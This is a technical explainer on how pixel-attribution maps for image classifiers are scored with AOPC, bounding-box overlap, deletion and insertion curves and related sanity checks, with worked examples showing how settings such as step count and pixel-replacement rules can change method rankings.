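# Evaluating pixel-attribution maps with AOPC and bounding-box overlap: how the metrics work and how far their rankings can be trusted

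## What an attribution map claims and the two ways of scoring it

A pixel-attribution map is an array that gives each pixel of an image a score for how much it mattered to one output of an image classifier. Researchers usually show it as a colour overlay on the image, and many call it a heatmap or a saliency map. Engineers use these maps to find out why a network labelled an image as it did. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a technical review, describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A good map for one of that classifier's mistakes would give the snow pixels high scores.

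Dozens of methods produce these maps, and they often give different maps for the same prediction, so people choosing a method need a way to score the results. Two metrics are common. The Area Over the Perturbation Curve (AOPC) compares the map with the model. The evaluator removes regions of the image in order of their scores, highest first, and averages the drop in the classifier's output. Bounding-box overlap compares the map with an annotator's idea of where the object is, by measuring how much of the map lies inside the rectangle the annotator drew around the labelled object.

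### One image, one model, one number

A classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of $d$ pixel values, and returns one number for each class. The last layer of the network produces logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can take any real value. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The class score is the number the model gives the class in question, either the logit or the probability. Wang and colleagues allow both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, uses the logit. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) uses the probability of the top class to compute AOPC.

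The choice between logit and probability matters. Suppose the logits for three classes are 6, 2 and 1, which gives the first class a probability of about 0.98. Lowering its logit by 2 reduces the probability to 0.84, and lowering it by another 2 reduces it to 0.42, a much larger drop. If instead the first logit stays at 6 and the second rises from 2 to 6, the first class's probability falls to about 0.50 even though its own logit hasn't changed. A benchmark can compute its maps on the logit and its AOPC on the probability, so a reader has to check which one each uses.

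An attribution method takes the model $f$ and the image $x$ and returns $d$ scores, one per pixel. The resulting map is a claim about only that image, that network and one class. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced AOPC, gives the example of a bicycle. Wheels and handlebars may distinguish bicycles on average, but if both are hidden in a particular photograph, its map has to mark something else, perhaps the cyclist. The map also changes with the class. For a handwritten 3, the gap on the upper left counts against the class "9", because a stroke there would close the loop.

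What a high score means also depends on the method. For example, suppose a model computes $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ from two pixels, and the image is $x = (0, 2)$. The gradient is $(3, 1)$, so a gradient map ranks the first pixel higher. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives $(0, 2)$, which ranks the second pixel higher. Both maps are right about the model, because the gradient shows which pixel would change the output most if altered slightly, while the product shows which pixel contributed to the output the model gave. Samek and colleagues use a car to draw the same distinction between asking what in the picture is evidence for a car and asking what change would make the picture more or less like one.

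### How the methods arrive at their scores

Gradient saliency, the simplest method, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A colour pixel has three channels, so the method usually combines their derivatives by taking the largest absolute value or another norm, which discards the sign. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value and keeps the sign.

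Integrated Gradients deals with a weakness of the plain gradient, which can be close to zero for a feature on which the model depends heavily, because the score has already levelled off. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often all black, to the real image, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

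The scores add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, a property known as completeness. But the formula gives a black pixel a score of zero when the baseline is black, however much that pixel matters. SmoothGrad is an add-on that works with any underlying method. It averages the method's maps over many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise.

Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass that computes the gradient. At every rectified linear unit (ReLU), a component that outputs zero for negative inputs, it discards negative gradients, so the map cannot show evidence against the class. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. This produces a coarse grid, which the software stretches to the size of the image.

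Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and redistributes it backward through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same from layer to layer, at least in the strict versions. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. In a ReLU network without bias terms, ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, so a ranking can list the same map under two names. Tomsett and colleagues computed gradient times input because of this equivalence and its simpler formula. Deep Taylor decomposition also redistributes the output layer by layer, but it derives its rules from Taylor expansions around a root point, an input at which the quantity being explained is zero, and its scores are never negative.

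SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A pixel's score is the average change in the output when that pixel is added to a group of others, taken over all possible groups. An image has too many groups to try them all, so practical versions approximate the average. They also need a way to fill in absent pixels. One can draw the missing values from a reference distribution regardless of the neighbouring pixels, or average over the values that are likely given the pixels still present. Sarpong and Commey note that these two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

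Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers one patch at a time, for instance with grey, and records how far the class score falls. AOPC does almost the same thing, except that it leaves the earlier patches covered. Because the two are so similar, one would expect occlusion maps to have an advantage on that metric.

### Why there is no answer key

An attribution map for an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores, but the prediction it explains is a single number. Infinitely many maps are possible, even if the scores must add up to the prediction. Researchers narrow the choice with axioms such as completeness, or the rule that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same map. But Tomsett and colleagues point out that a useless map, with the same score for every pixel, can satisfy several of the proposed axioms. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes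 assumptions, so asking which of two maps is correct usually comes down to asking which assumptions one prefers. That seems right for the exact scores, but a map that puts all its weight on pixels the network ignores is wrong under almost any interpretation.

Human annotation can't fill the gap. An annotator knows where the dog is, but not what the network made of it.

Researchers can build a task in which the relevant region is known. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Each network can reach high accuracy only by using one object and ignoring the other, so a map for the first should mark the shape and a map for the second should mark the digit. The task establishes which region is relevant,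 but not the correct score for each pixel in it. Nor does it show whether a method that does well on toy pictures also does well on photographs. Tomsett and colleagues tried a similar approach, using rule-generated images from tests of human visual reasoning. They abandoned it because the ground truth was available only for very simple models, and the results did not indicate what happened with more complex ones.

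Without an answer key, people judge a map by whether it makes sense to them, but a map can look sensible because of the image rather than the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) compares the output of several methods with that of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training data. The pictures are strikingly similar. Given a photograph of a bird, the edge detector would draw the same outline regardless of the network, yet someone who sees that outline in an attribution map will readily conclude that the network used the bird. Methods that multiply by the input also produce this effect, for a different reason: the image is a factor in the map and shows through even when the other factor is random.

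### Faithfulness and agreement with a person

Faithfulness is how accurately a map reflects what the model used. Tomsett and colleagues call it fidelity. Agreement with a person's idea of the object is a separate property, and the wolf classifier shows how the two can differ. Suppose the picture shows a husky in snow and an annotator has drawn a box around the dog. The table gives the scores each metric would return if it worked perfectly.

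| What the model relied on | Map highlights the dog | Map highlights the snow |
|---|---|---|
| The dog | high box overlap, high AOPC | low box overlap, low AOPC |
| The snow | high box overlap, low AOPC | low box overlap, high AOPC |

Box overlap is the same in both rows because the model affects it only through the map. A method that merely reproduces the image will score well even when the model relied on the snow, which is why Wang and colleagues warn that localisation tests can pass an explanation that has missed the cause of an error. They classify such tests as measuring "explainability", meaning how much a map helps people understand a decision, and tests that remove pixels as measuring faithfulness.

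The same problem arises in medical imaging. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast MRI, describes a map that marks the lesion even though altering the marked region hardly changes the prediction. It also describes the reverse, a faithful map that gives a clinician no useful information because the model relies on a confounder. The first is more dangerous in a hospital because it reassures the clinician. For models that label an image pixel by pixel, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that researchers almost always judge attribution maps by appearance.

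Samek and colleagues cautioned that a heatmap is not a segmentation mask. A mask can cover a handwritten 3 exactly without showing what distinguishes it from an 8. Part of the evidence for a 3 is the empty space on the left where an 8 would have strokes, and that space contains no object to draw a box around.

Of the two metrics, only AOPC addresses faithfulness, and it does so indirectly. Removing pixels also damages the image, so the class score may fall because of the damage rather than the loss of anything the model used. Box overlap leaves the image intact, but it provides no evidence that the model relied on the object, so a benchmark has to get that evidence from another source.

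### Reference maps

A meaningless map usually scores above zero on both metrics. It gets some AOPC because removing enough of an image in any order usually makes the class score collapse. It also gets some box overlap by chance. If the box takes up 40% of the image, a map of random scores will have, on average, 40% of its total inside the box. To interpret a score, an evaluator runs the same metric on reference maps, which are made without using the model.

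Random scores are the weakest reference. Samek and colleagues report AOPC relative to a random ordering of the regions. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of crop disease classification, also compares Grad-CAM with a random control when it removes and restores parts of leaf images. An edge detector is harder to beat because it responds to the image, though not to the network, and objects tend to have more edges than sky or grass. Tomsett and colleagues use the Sobel filter, which computes differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A third option is a centred blob, with the highest scores in the middle of the frame and lower ones towards the border. It depends on neither the image nor the network. But Yona and Greenfeld observe that pictures in ImageNet, the photo collection behind many of these benchmarks, tend to show a single centred object, so the blob may reach a respectable box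 overlap on them. If a method can't beat the blob on a metric, its score on that metric is no evidence that its maps reflect the model.

### Randomising the network's weights

Reference maps put the metric's scores in proportion. One can also test the attribution method directly, by destroying what the network has learned and looking at whether the map changes. This is the parameter-randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues. The evaluator computes a map with the trained network, replaces the weights of the output layer with random ones, computes the map again, and continues downwards layer by layer until nothing learned remains. In another version the evaluator randomises a single layer and leaves the others alone. A rank correlation or an index of visual similarity then measures how much of the original map survives. If the map barely changes, it can't be of much use for debugging, since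 it would look the same for a network that had learned nothing. (Adebayo and colleagues pair this with a second check, in which they train a network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of the properly trained one.)

Software has made the check routine. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, can randomise the layers from the top down, from the bottom up, or one at a time, as *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) describes. The result can still depend on how the maps are compared. Randomisation may flip the signs of the scores but leave their sizes unchanged, and the maps will then look similar if the correlation uses absolute values but not if it uses signed ones.

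An edge detector fails the check, as it should, but pure noise passes it, because the similarity between two maps of independent random scores is about as low as it can be. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, conclude that the check can't separate sensitivity to the model from noise in the map. They also show why a faithful map should not change completely. As long as the lower layers keep their trained weights, a pixel to which those layers do not respond cannot affect the output, whatever the weights in the upper layers. A faithful map therefore gives that pixel a score of zero both before and after the upper layers are randomized, so some similarity should remain.

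Yona and Greenfeld raise a different objection, about the images used in the check. When the image is a handwritten digit on an empty background, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. Correct maps for the trained and untrained networks would then both mark the digit, and their similarity would come from the task and not show that the method ignores the weights. Yona and Greenfeld propose running the check on tasks where the two networks should respond to different parts of the image. None of these critics disputes that a map should depend on the model, but they object to using the check to rank methods or to reject one based on a single task. Their arguments on both points look sound.

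## Computing AOPC step by step

AOPC began with an experiment on handwritten digits. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and tested whether its pixel scores corresponded to anything in the network. They used MNIST, a collection of small digit images in which nearly every pixel is either black or white. With white coded as −1 and black as 1, multiplying a pixel by −1 flips its colour. They flipped the highest-scoring pixels first and recorded the network's output for the true digit.

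Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the output drop quickly, while starting with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero made it drop far more slowly. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 also turned it into an 8, which fits the maps, because some of the highest scores were in the blank space on the 3's left side.

Bach and colleagues described this analysis as only "semi-quantitative". They compared curves and did not reduce them to a number. Flipping also depends on two-colour images, since a brown pixel in a photograph has no obvious opposite. Samek and colleagues extended the procedure to colour photographs. They removed small square regions instead of single pixels, allowed any rule for replacing what was there, and summarised the curve in one number, the AOPC. (Samek and colleagues published the journal version in 2017, so many papers cite the metric under that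 year.)

### The formula and a four-region example

The evaluator divides the image $x_0$ into regions and sorts them by their scores in the map, highest first. Removing the first region gives $x_1$, removing the second as well gives $x_2$, and so on. Regions stay removed. This order has the name "most relevant first", or MoRF, and plotting the class score $f(x_k)$ against the number of steps $k$ gives the perturbation curve. After $L$ steps,

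$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(f(x_0) - f(x_k)\big) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. Each term is the drop from the original class score, so a higher AOPC is better. For a single image, AOPC equals the original score minus the average height of the curve.

Suppose an image has four regions, A, B, C and D, and the network gives the image's class a probability of 0.90. Map 1 ranks the regions A, B, C, D, and Map 2 ranks them C, A, B, D.

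| Step | Map 1 removes | Class score | Drop | Map 2 removes | Class score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.90 | 0 | nothing | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.40 | C | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | B | 0.30 | 0.60 | A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | C | 0.20 | 0.70 | B | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | D | 0.10 | 0.80 | D | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The drops for map 1 add up to 2.50, and dividing by 5 gives an AOPC of 0.50. For map 2 they add up to 2.05, which gives 0.41. After three steps, A, B and C are gone under both maps, so the two images are identical from there on. The whole difference of 0.09 comes from the first two steps.

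The term for $k = 0$ is always zero, so Tomsett and colleagues can start their sum at $k = 1$ and get the same result, as long as they still divide by $L+1$. Code that divides by $L$ instead returns 0.63 and 0.51 for the same two maps. This doesn't affect rankings within one benchmark, but it does affect comparisons with scores from someone else's table.

### Settings that change the result

AOPC can be computed from either logits or probabilities. With probabilities, it can't exceed the original score. With logits it can, because a logit can fall below zero. Bach and colleagues printed both outputs beside their flipped digits. The evaluator also has to track the same class throughout. Samek and colleagues computed each map for the class the network predicted on the intact image, so the test needs no labels. Tomsett and colleagues define the score as the probability of the highest-probability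 class. If that were implemented as the maximum over all classes at every step, the curve would switch to a different class when the prediction changed, and could rise again after the original class's probability had fallen to near zero.

Images also start from different scores, and one that starts at 0.95 can contribute more to the average than one that starts at 0.40. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), which applies the procedure to a language model's input words, divides every score by the score of the intact input, so that all curves start at 1. The same division would turn the AOPCs of 0.50 and 0.41 into 0.56 and 0.46. The division makes images count more equally, but an image the network was hardly sure about then has as much influence as one it recognised clearly.

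The next step is to choose the size of the regions. Samek and colleagues used squares of 9 by 9 pixels. Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels, because using squares assumes something about how large the relevant features are and how much detail the map contains. Their images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so one pixel covered 0.1% of the picture, close to the 0.16% that a 9 by 9 square covers in a typical ImageNet picture. On a large photograph, removing one pixel usually destroys very little information, since its neighbours look much the same. Large squares, however, can hide differences between maps, because a map that picks out three exact pixels and one that marks the general area may lead to the same square being removed.

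A map scores pixels, so an evaluator who removes regions needs a rule for ranking them. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) describes the procedure as sorting regions by the score of the central pixel. The evaluator can also sort them by the sum of their pixel scores, which can give quite a different order on a noisy map. If the evaluator sorts by absolute value, regions that count against the class may come first, and removing those tends to raise the class score and lower the AOPC. The evaluator also needs a rule for breaking ties. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so large parts of its map can be tied, and a program that breaks ties from left to right will remove those parts in an order unrelated to the network.

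The number of steps, $L$, determines how much of the ranking the metric covers. With $L = 1$, the example gives $(0 + 0.40)/2 = 0.20$ for map 1 and $(0 + 0.10)/2 = 0.05$ for map 2. Map 1 scores four times as high as map 2, compared with about 1.2 times as high at $L = 4$, although the model and the maps are the same. A small $L$ tests whether a map ranks the most important regions first, while a large $L$ also includes many steps at which little of the image remains and all maps give similar results. *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation* (2020) stops after masking 5% of the pixels. In longer runs, two curves can cross, and then the choice of $L$ determines which map scores higher.

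Each step should also remove the same amount of the image for every method. Brahimi, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Interpretable Architecture for Plant Diseases Classification*, instead rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and erased pixels by score band, starting with those above 0.9 and leaving those at exactly zero for an eleventh and last step. Their own method gave 13% of pixels a score above 0.9, so its first step erased at least that much of the image. Grad-CAM, gradient and deep Taylor maps had mostly very small values, so most of their pixels were erased in late steps. Their method reached an AOPC of 0.907, against 0.587 for Grad-CAM and 0.294 for deep Taylor. Deep Taylor came last even though Brahimi and colleagues had praised its maps as clear and as marking almost the same regions as their own. Some of the gap probably reflects how each method's scores were spread between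 0 and 1.

The last setting is the random reference. Suppose that averaging over many random orders in the four-region example gives class scores of 0.72, 0.50, 0.28 and 0.10. The random AOPC is then 0.40. Subtracting it leaves 0.10 for map 1 and 0.01 for map 2, so map 2's raw score of 0.41 is hardly better than chance. Subtraction can't change the order of the methods on a given set of images, because every method loses the same amount. But it gives a negative score to any method that does worse than random, which an evaluator who reports only raw values would miss.

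### What Samek and colleagues found

Samek and colleagues tested two networks that other researchers had trained. One classified ImageNet photographs, and the other recognised scenes in MIT Places and SUN397. They took 5,040 images from each dataset, divided them into non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and replaced the removed squares with uniform random values. They removed 100 squares from each image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated the procedure 10 times to average out the random filling. This required about five million runs of the network for each method and dataset. Two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores, and they describe the sample size as a compromise with computing time.

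They compared LRP with deconvolution maps and with sensitivity maps, their name for gradient saliency. Deconvolution sends a signal backward from the output through the network's filters and discards negative values at each ReLU. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, deconvolution came second, and sensitivity maps came last, in one case scoring below a random order. The ε-LRP variant did slightly better than an LRP variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

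Compressed file size, a rough measure of noise, gave the same ranking. LRP maps averaged about 154 kilobytes as PNG files, deconvolution maps about 165 and sensitivity maps about 180. Smaller files suggest cleaner maps, although a blank map would have the smallest file.

Several of the authors had also developed LRP, so readers may wonder whether the test favors it. They answer that removing regions does not use the conservation rule on which LRP depends, and that the networks' training objective, if anything, put LRP at a slight disadvantage. The first point is fair. But replacing a whole square with noise is a large change, and gradients measure the effect of small ones. The result therefore shows only that LRP was better at finding regions whose destruction lowers the class score, not that the gradients were wrong about small changes.

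### Starting from the other end

An evaluator can also remove the least relevant regions first (LeRF). With a good map, the class score should then stay high for as long as possible, so a lower AOPC is better. Some papers on text models call the two orders MIF and LIF, for most and least influential first.

In the example, map 1 in reverse removes D, C, B, A. Suppose the class scores are 0.88, 0.70, 0.38 and 0.10. The AOPC is 0.31. Map 2 in reverse removes D, B, A, C, and with scores of 0.88, 0.55, 0.22 and 0.10 its AOPC is 0.37. Map 1 is better in this direction too. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) combines the directions in the Area Between Perturbation Curves (ABPC), the average gap between the LeRF curve and the MoRF curve:

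$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_{\mathrm{LeRF}}(k) - s_{\mathrm{MoRF}}(k)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps and $s$ is the class score. Map 1 gets 0.24 and map 2 gets 0.05. A random order gets about zero because reversing it gives another random order, so ABPC has a natural reference point that raw AOPC lacks.

The lowest-ranked regions are supposed to be irrelevant in sensitivity and deep Taylor maps, which have no negative scores, but to count against the class in SHAP and gradient times input maps, which do. Perturbing regions that count against the class first can raise the class score above its original value. Bach and colleagues avoided this by sorting their comparison pixels by how close their attribution scores were to zero.

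The two directions can rank methods differently. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues that this is expected when parts of an image carry the same information. In a photograph with a large area of sky, if a map scatters its high scores over the whole picture, some of the sky survives whichever end the evaluator starts from, and the class score stays high. That looks bad in MoRF order and good in LeRF order. If another map gives its highest scores to the entire sky, MoRF removal takes away all of it and the class score falls. On this account, the disagreement reflects redundancy in the images and needn't come from a fault in the metric. This explanation is plausible, and it is a good reason to report both directions, since either one alone would hide the difference.

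### Deletion and insertion

Many later papers use the terms deletion and insertion for nearly the same measurements. The terms come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which also introduced an attribution method of that name. The method covers the image with thousands of random masks, one at a time, records the class probability for each, and averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities. It needs no access to the network's internals.

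Deletion removes pixels in MoRF order and measures the area under the curve of the class probability, so a lower value is better. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, this area is roughly the average height of the curve, and for a single image

$$\mathrm{AOPC} \approx f(x_0) - \text{deletion area}$$

In the four-region example, the average heights are 0.40 for map 1 and 0.49 for map 2. Subtracting them from 0.90 gives the AOPCs of 0.50 and 0.41. Deletion code usually computes the area with trapezoids, which gives 0.375 and 0.4875 and still ranks map 1 first. AOPC and deletion will therefore rank methods alike if they use the same images, steps, class scores and pixel replacement, apart from small rounding effects when the run stops early. Published versions seldom share all these settings. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant and continued until no original pixels were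 left, while Samek and colleagues used noise and stopped at 15.7% of the image.

Insertion starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the original pixels, highest scores first. A higher area under the curve is better. Restoring only the top 30% of pixels gives the same image as removing the bottom 70%, so insertion is the LeRF curve read backwards, provided that both replace pixels in the same way. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) limits its experiments to MoRF and LeRF because they can be converted into deletion and insertion. In *RISE*, the conversion isn't exact because deletion uses a constant and insertion uses a blur.

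Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet. With ResNet50, a common image classifier, the results were as follows.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. The methods ranked in the same order on a second network, VGG16. RISE's first place is not very surprising, because it builds its maps by dimming pixels to zero and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero. Occlusion's last place is more surprising, because the method closely resembles the test. Petsiuk and colleagues used an occlusion window of 64 by 64 pixels, more than a quarter of the image's width, which may have made the maps too coarse to benefit from this resemblance.

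According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion rewards maps that concentrate on a small, decisive area, while insertion rewards maps that spread out, because these restore secondary information along with the main object. The paper prefers deletion because it stays closer to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it. This is true of the first steps of deletion, but a full run, as in *RISE*, also passes through almost entirely blank images, so the argument is stronger for short runs.

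### Why the size of the scores doesn't count

AOPC uses a map only to sort the regions. If map 1 gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.40, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.09, its AOPC is 0.50, and it would still be 0.50 if the scores were 100, 3, 2 and 1. With the first scores, B is half as important as A, while with the second, A is practically the whole explanation. A person looking at the two colour overlays would get different ideas of the model.

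Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, demonstrate the problem by adding a constant to every score in a map. The overlay becomes hazy, since even irrelevant pixels now have some colour, but deletion and insertion don't change at all. Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), adds a penalty for scores of the wrong size. At each step it compares two curves. The model response is the class probability, rescaled to run between 0 and 1. The density response is the share of the map's total attribution, ignoring signs, that belongs to the pixels inserted so far or, in the deletion version, to those not yet removed. The penalty at step $k$ is the gap between them:

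$$AP_k = |MR_k - DR_k|$$

The insertion version subtracts the area under the penalty curve from the area under the model response. The deletion version adds the penalty area because a lower deletion score is better.

In the four-region example, the class score for map 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which rescales to 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. If the map gives the regions scores of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, exactly the drop that each removal caused, the shares of attribution still in the image are also 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0, and the penalty is zero throughout. Adding 0.20 to every score leaves the order and the AOPC unchanged, but the remaining shares become 1, 0.625, 0.375, 0.1875 and 0. The penalty is then 0.125 after the first and second removals and about 0.06 after the third.

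For a photograph of a warplane, the penalty reverses the ranking of a variant of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. On the model response alone, the Integrated Gradients variant scores 0.992 and Guided Backpropagation scores 0.975. The Integrated Gradients map is noisy and receives a penalty of 0.183, compared with 0.067 for Guided Backpropagation, so the final scores are 0.809 and 0.908. Walker and colleagues also tested offsets of 5% to 50% of the largest score on 1,000 images from each of two datasets. The offsets changed the MAS score in every case but had no effect on the older metrics.

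That response follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence that the new ranking is closer to the truth. In the warplane example, Walker and colleagues judge the Guided Backpropagation map better on its appearance, because it is sharper and less noisy. MAS also assumes that a region's score should be proportional to the drop in output when that region is removed in this particular order. Even a correct map can fail this test. If two regions contain the same evidence, a fair division would give them equal scores, but removing the first may leave the output unchanged and removing the second may cause the whole drop. MAS is a reasonable extra check for methods whose scores are meant as shares of the output, but it penalises other methods, such as plain gradients, for lacking a property they were never meant to have.

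Tomsett and colleagues describe an older metric that also depends on the size of the scores. This metric, "faithfulness" in a narrow sense, is due to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. It alters one pixel at a time, restoring each before altering the next so that earlier removals have no effect, and correlates the resulting changes in output with the scores. But adding a constant to all the scores leaves the correlation unchanged, so the metric would not detect the haze that Walker and colleagues complain about.

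### Settings in recent papers

Papers from 2026 still use perturbation curves, with quite different settings. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* removes whole units of a three-dimensional scan in order of their SHAP values. It masks the units the same way when computing the SHAP values and when testing them, so, as the paper notes, the test establishes faithfulness only under that kind of masking.

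*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives attribution rules from game theory, uses the Quantus toolkit to measure the area under the pixel-flipping curve over the first 5% and the first 20% of flips. A smaller area is better. The main results are for 565 test images and a vision transformer, which is a network that processes an image as a set of small patches. Most of the values lie between 6 and 9. An average probability can't exceed 1, so the class score is presumably a logit, and the results can't be compared with the deletion areas in *RISE*.

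AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, had the best (lowest) score at both lengths, 7.77 over the first 5% and 6.43 over the first 20%. Lower in the ranking, the order depended on the length. The paper's own method did worse than TIBAV, another method designed for transformers, over the first 5% (8.27 against 8.13), but better over the first 20% (7.48 against 7.60). The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal, but if a paper printed only one of the two columns, the choice of column would determine which method looked better.

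The paper chose each method's settings in that table for how well the maps located the object. When it chose them for faithfulness instead, its own method's score over the first 20% improved from 7.48 to 6.78. Changing one method's settings therefore moved its score by 0.70, several times the 0.12 gap between that method and TIBAV.

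## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so an evaluator can remove a region only by replacing its pixels. The class score then depends on both the removed pixels and their replacements, and no replacement colour is neutral. For example, if a network recognises polar bears partly by their white fur, a white patch may count as evidence for the class and a black patch as evidence against it.

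Vision transformers are an exception, because they can run with some of their patches left out. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, treat this as a neutral way of removing pixels, since it involves no artificial ones. For other networks, the closest equivalent is an average over many possible fillings. If $S$ is the set of pixels that stay and $\bar{S}$ the set that goes, the class score without $\bar{S}$ is

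$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar{S}} \sim q}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big]$$

where $q$ is the distribution from which the new pixels come. As with SHAP, $q$ can depend on the pixels that remain, so that a gap in a lawn gets grass, or ignore them, so that the gap may get part of a bus. Each extra sample costs another run of the network, which is a reason to settle for one or a few.

### The rules in use

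*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) discusses the drawbacks of replacing removed pixels with the mean colour, random colours or blur. Blücher and colleagues add three replacement rules that use real images. The table combines the two lists.

| Rule | What goes into the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | The average colour of the dataset | Hardly changes pixels that already have that colour |
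| Random colours | A random value for each pixel | Adds fine noise that photographs don't contain |
| Blur | An average of the neighbouring pixels | May leave much of the evidence in place |
| Colour from the same image | One flat colour that occurs elsewhere in the picture | Adds a flat patch with hard edges |
| Training image | Pixels from a random training image | Adds parts of other objects |
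| Inpainting | New content that fits the surroundings | May redraw the missing object, and is slow with a diffusion model |

Some papers report replacing removed pixels with zero. Zero is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but it is the dataset mean if the software has already subtracted that mean from the values. Two benchmarks that both report "zero" may therefore have used different colours.

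The replacement rule can matter a lot, as the four-region example from the discussion of AOPC shows. Suppose the picture shows an elephant, and the class scores came from replacing pixels with random colours. The evaluator now repeats the test with the dataset mean, a dull grey. Region A is part of the elephant's grey flank, so the grey filling barely changes it. Region C is bright sky, where a grey square stands out.

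| Step | Map 1 removes | Class score | Drop | Map 2 removes | Class score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.90 | 0 | nothing | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0.82 | 0.08 | C | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | B | 0.70 | 0.20 | A | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 3 | C | 0.35 | 0.55 | B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 4 | D | 0.10 | 0.80 | D | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Map 1 now has an AOPC of 0.326 and map 2 has 0.40. With random colours, the scores were 0.50 and 0.41. The ranking has therefore reversed, even though the network, the image and both maps are the same. Tomsett and colleagues found that rankings can reverse in this way on real images too.

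### Damage, silhouettes and adversarial changes

The class score can fall or fail to fall for at least three reasons that have little to do with whether a map is faithful.

The altered image may be out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images the network was trained on. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that the fall in the output then reflects both the lost information and the damage done by the alteration. For example, removing pixels in random order scatters small holes over the whole picture, which can wreck the image even though the order does not identify important pixels. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) tested deletion with black pixels on 15 combinations of dataset and network. Lower scores are better on deletion, and maps of random scores averaged 0.302, slightly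 better than Grad-CAM's 0.310.

Subtracting the AOPC of a random removal order corrects for the average amount of damage to the image, but not for differences between maps, such as the scattered holes left by a noisy map and the single large hole left by a smooth one. Gevaert and colleagues limit the problem by masking at most 15% of the pixels, about the same share that Samek and colleagues removed.

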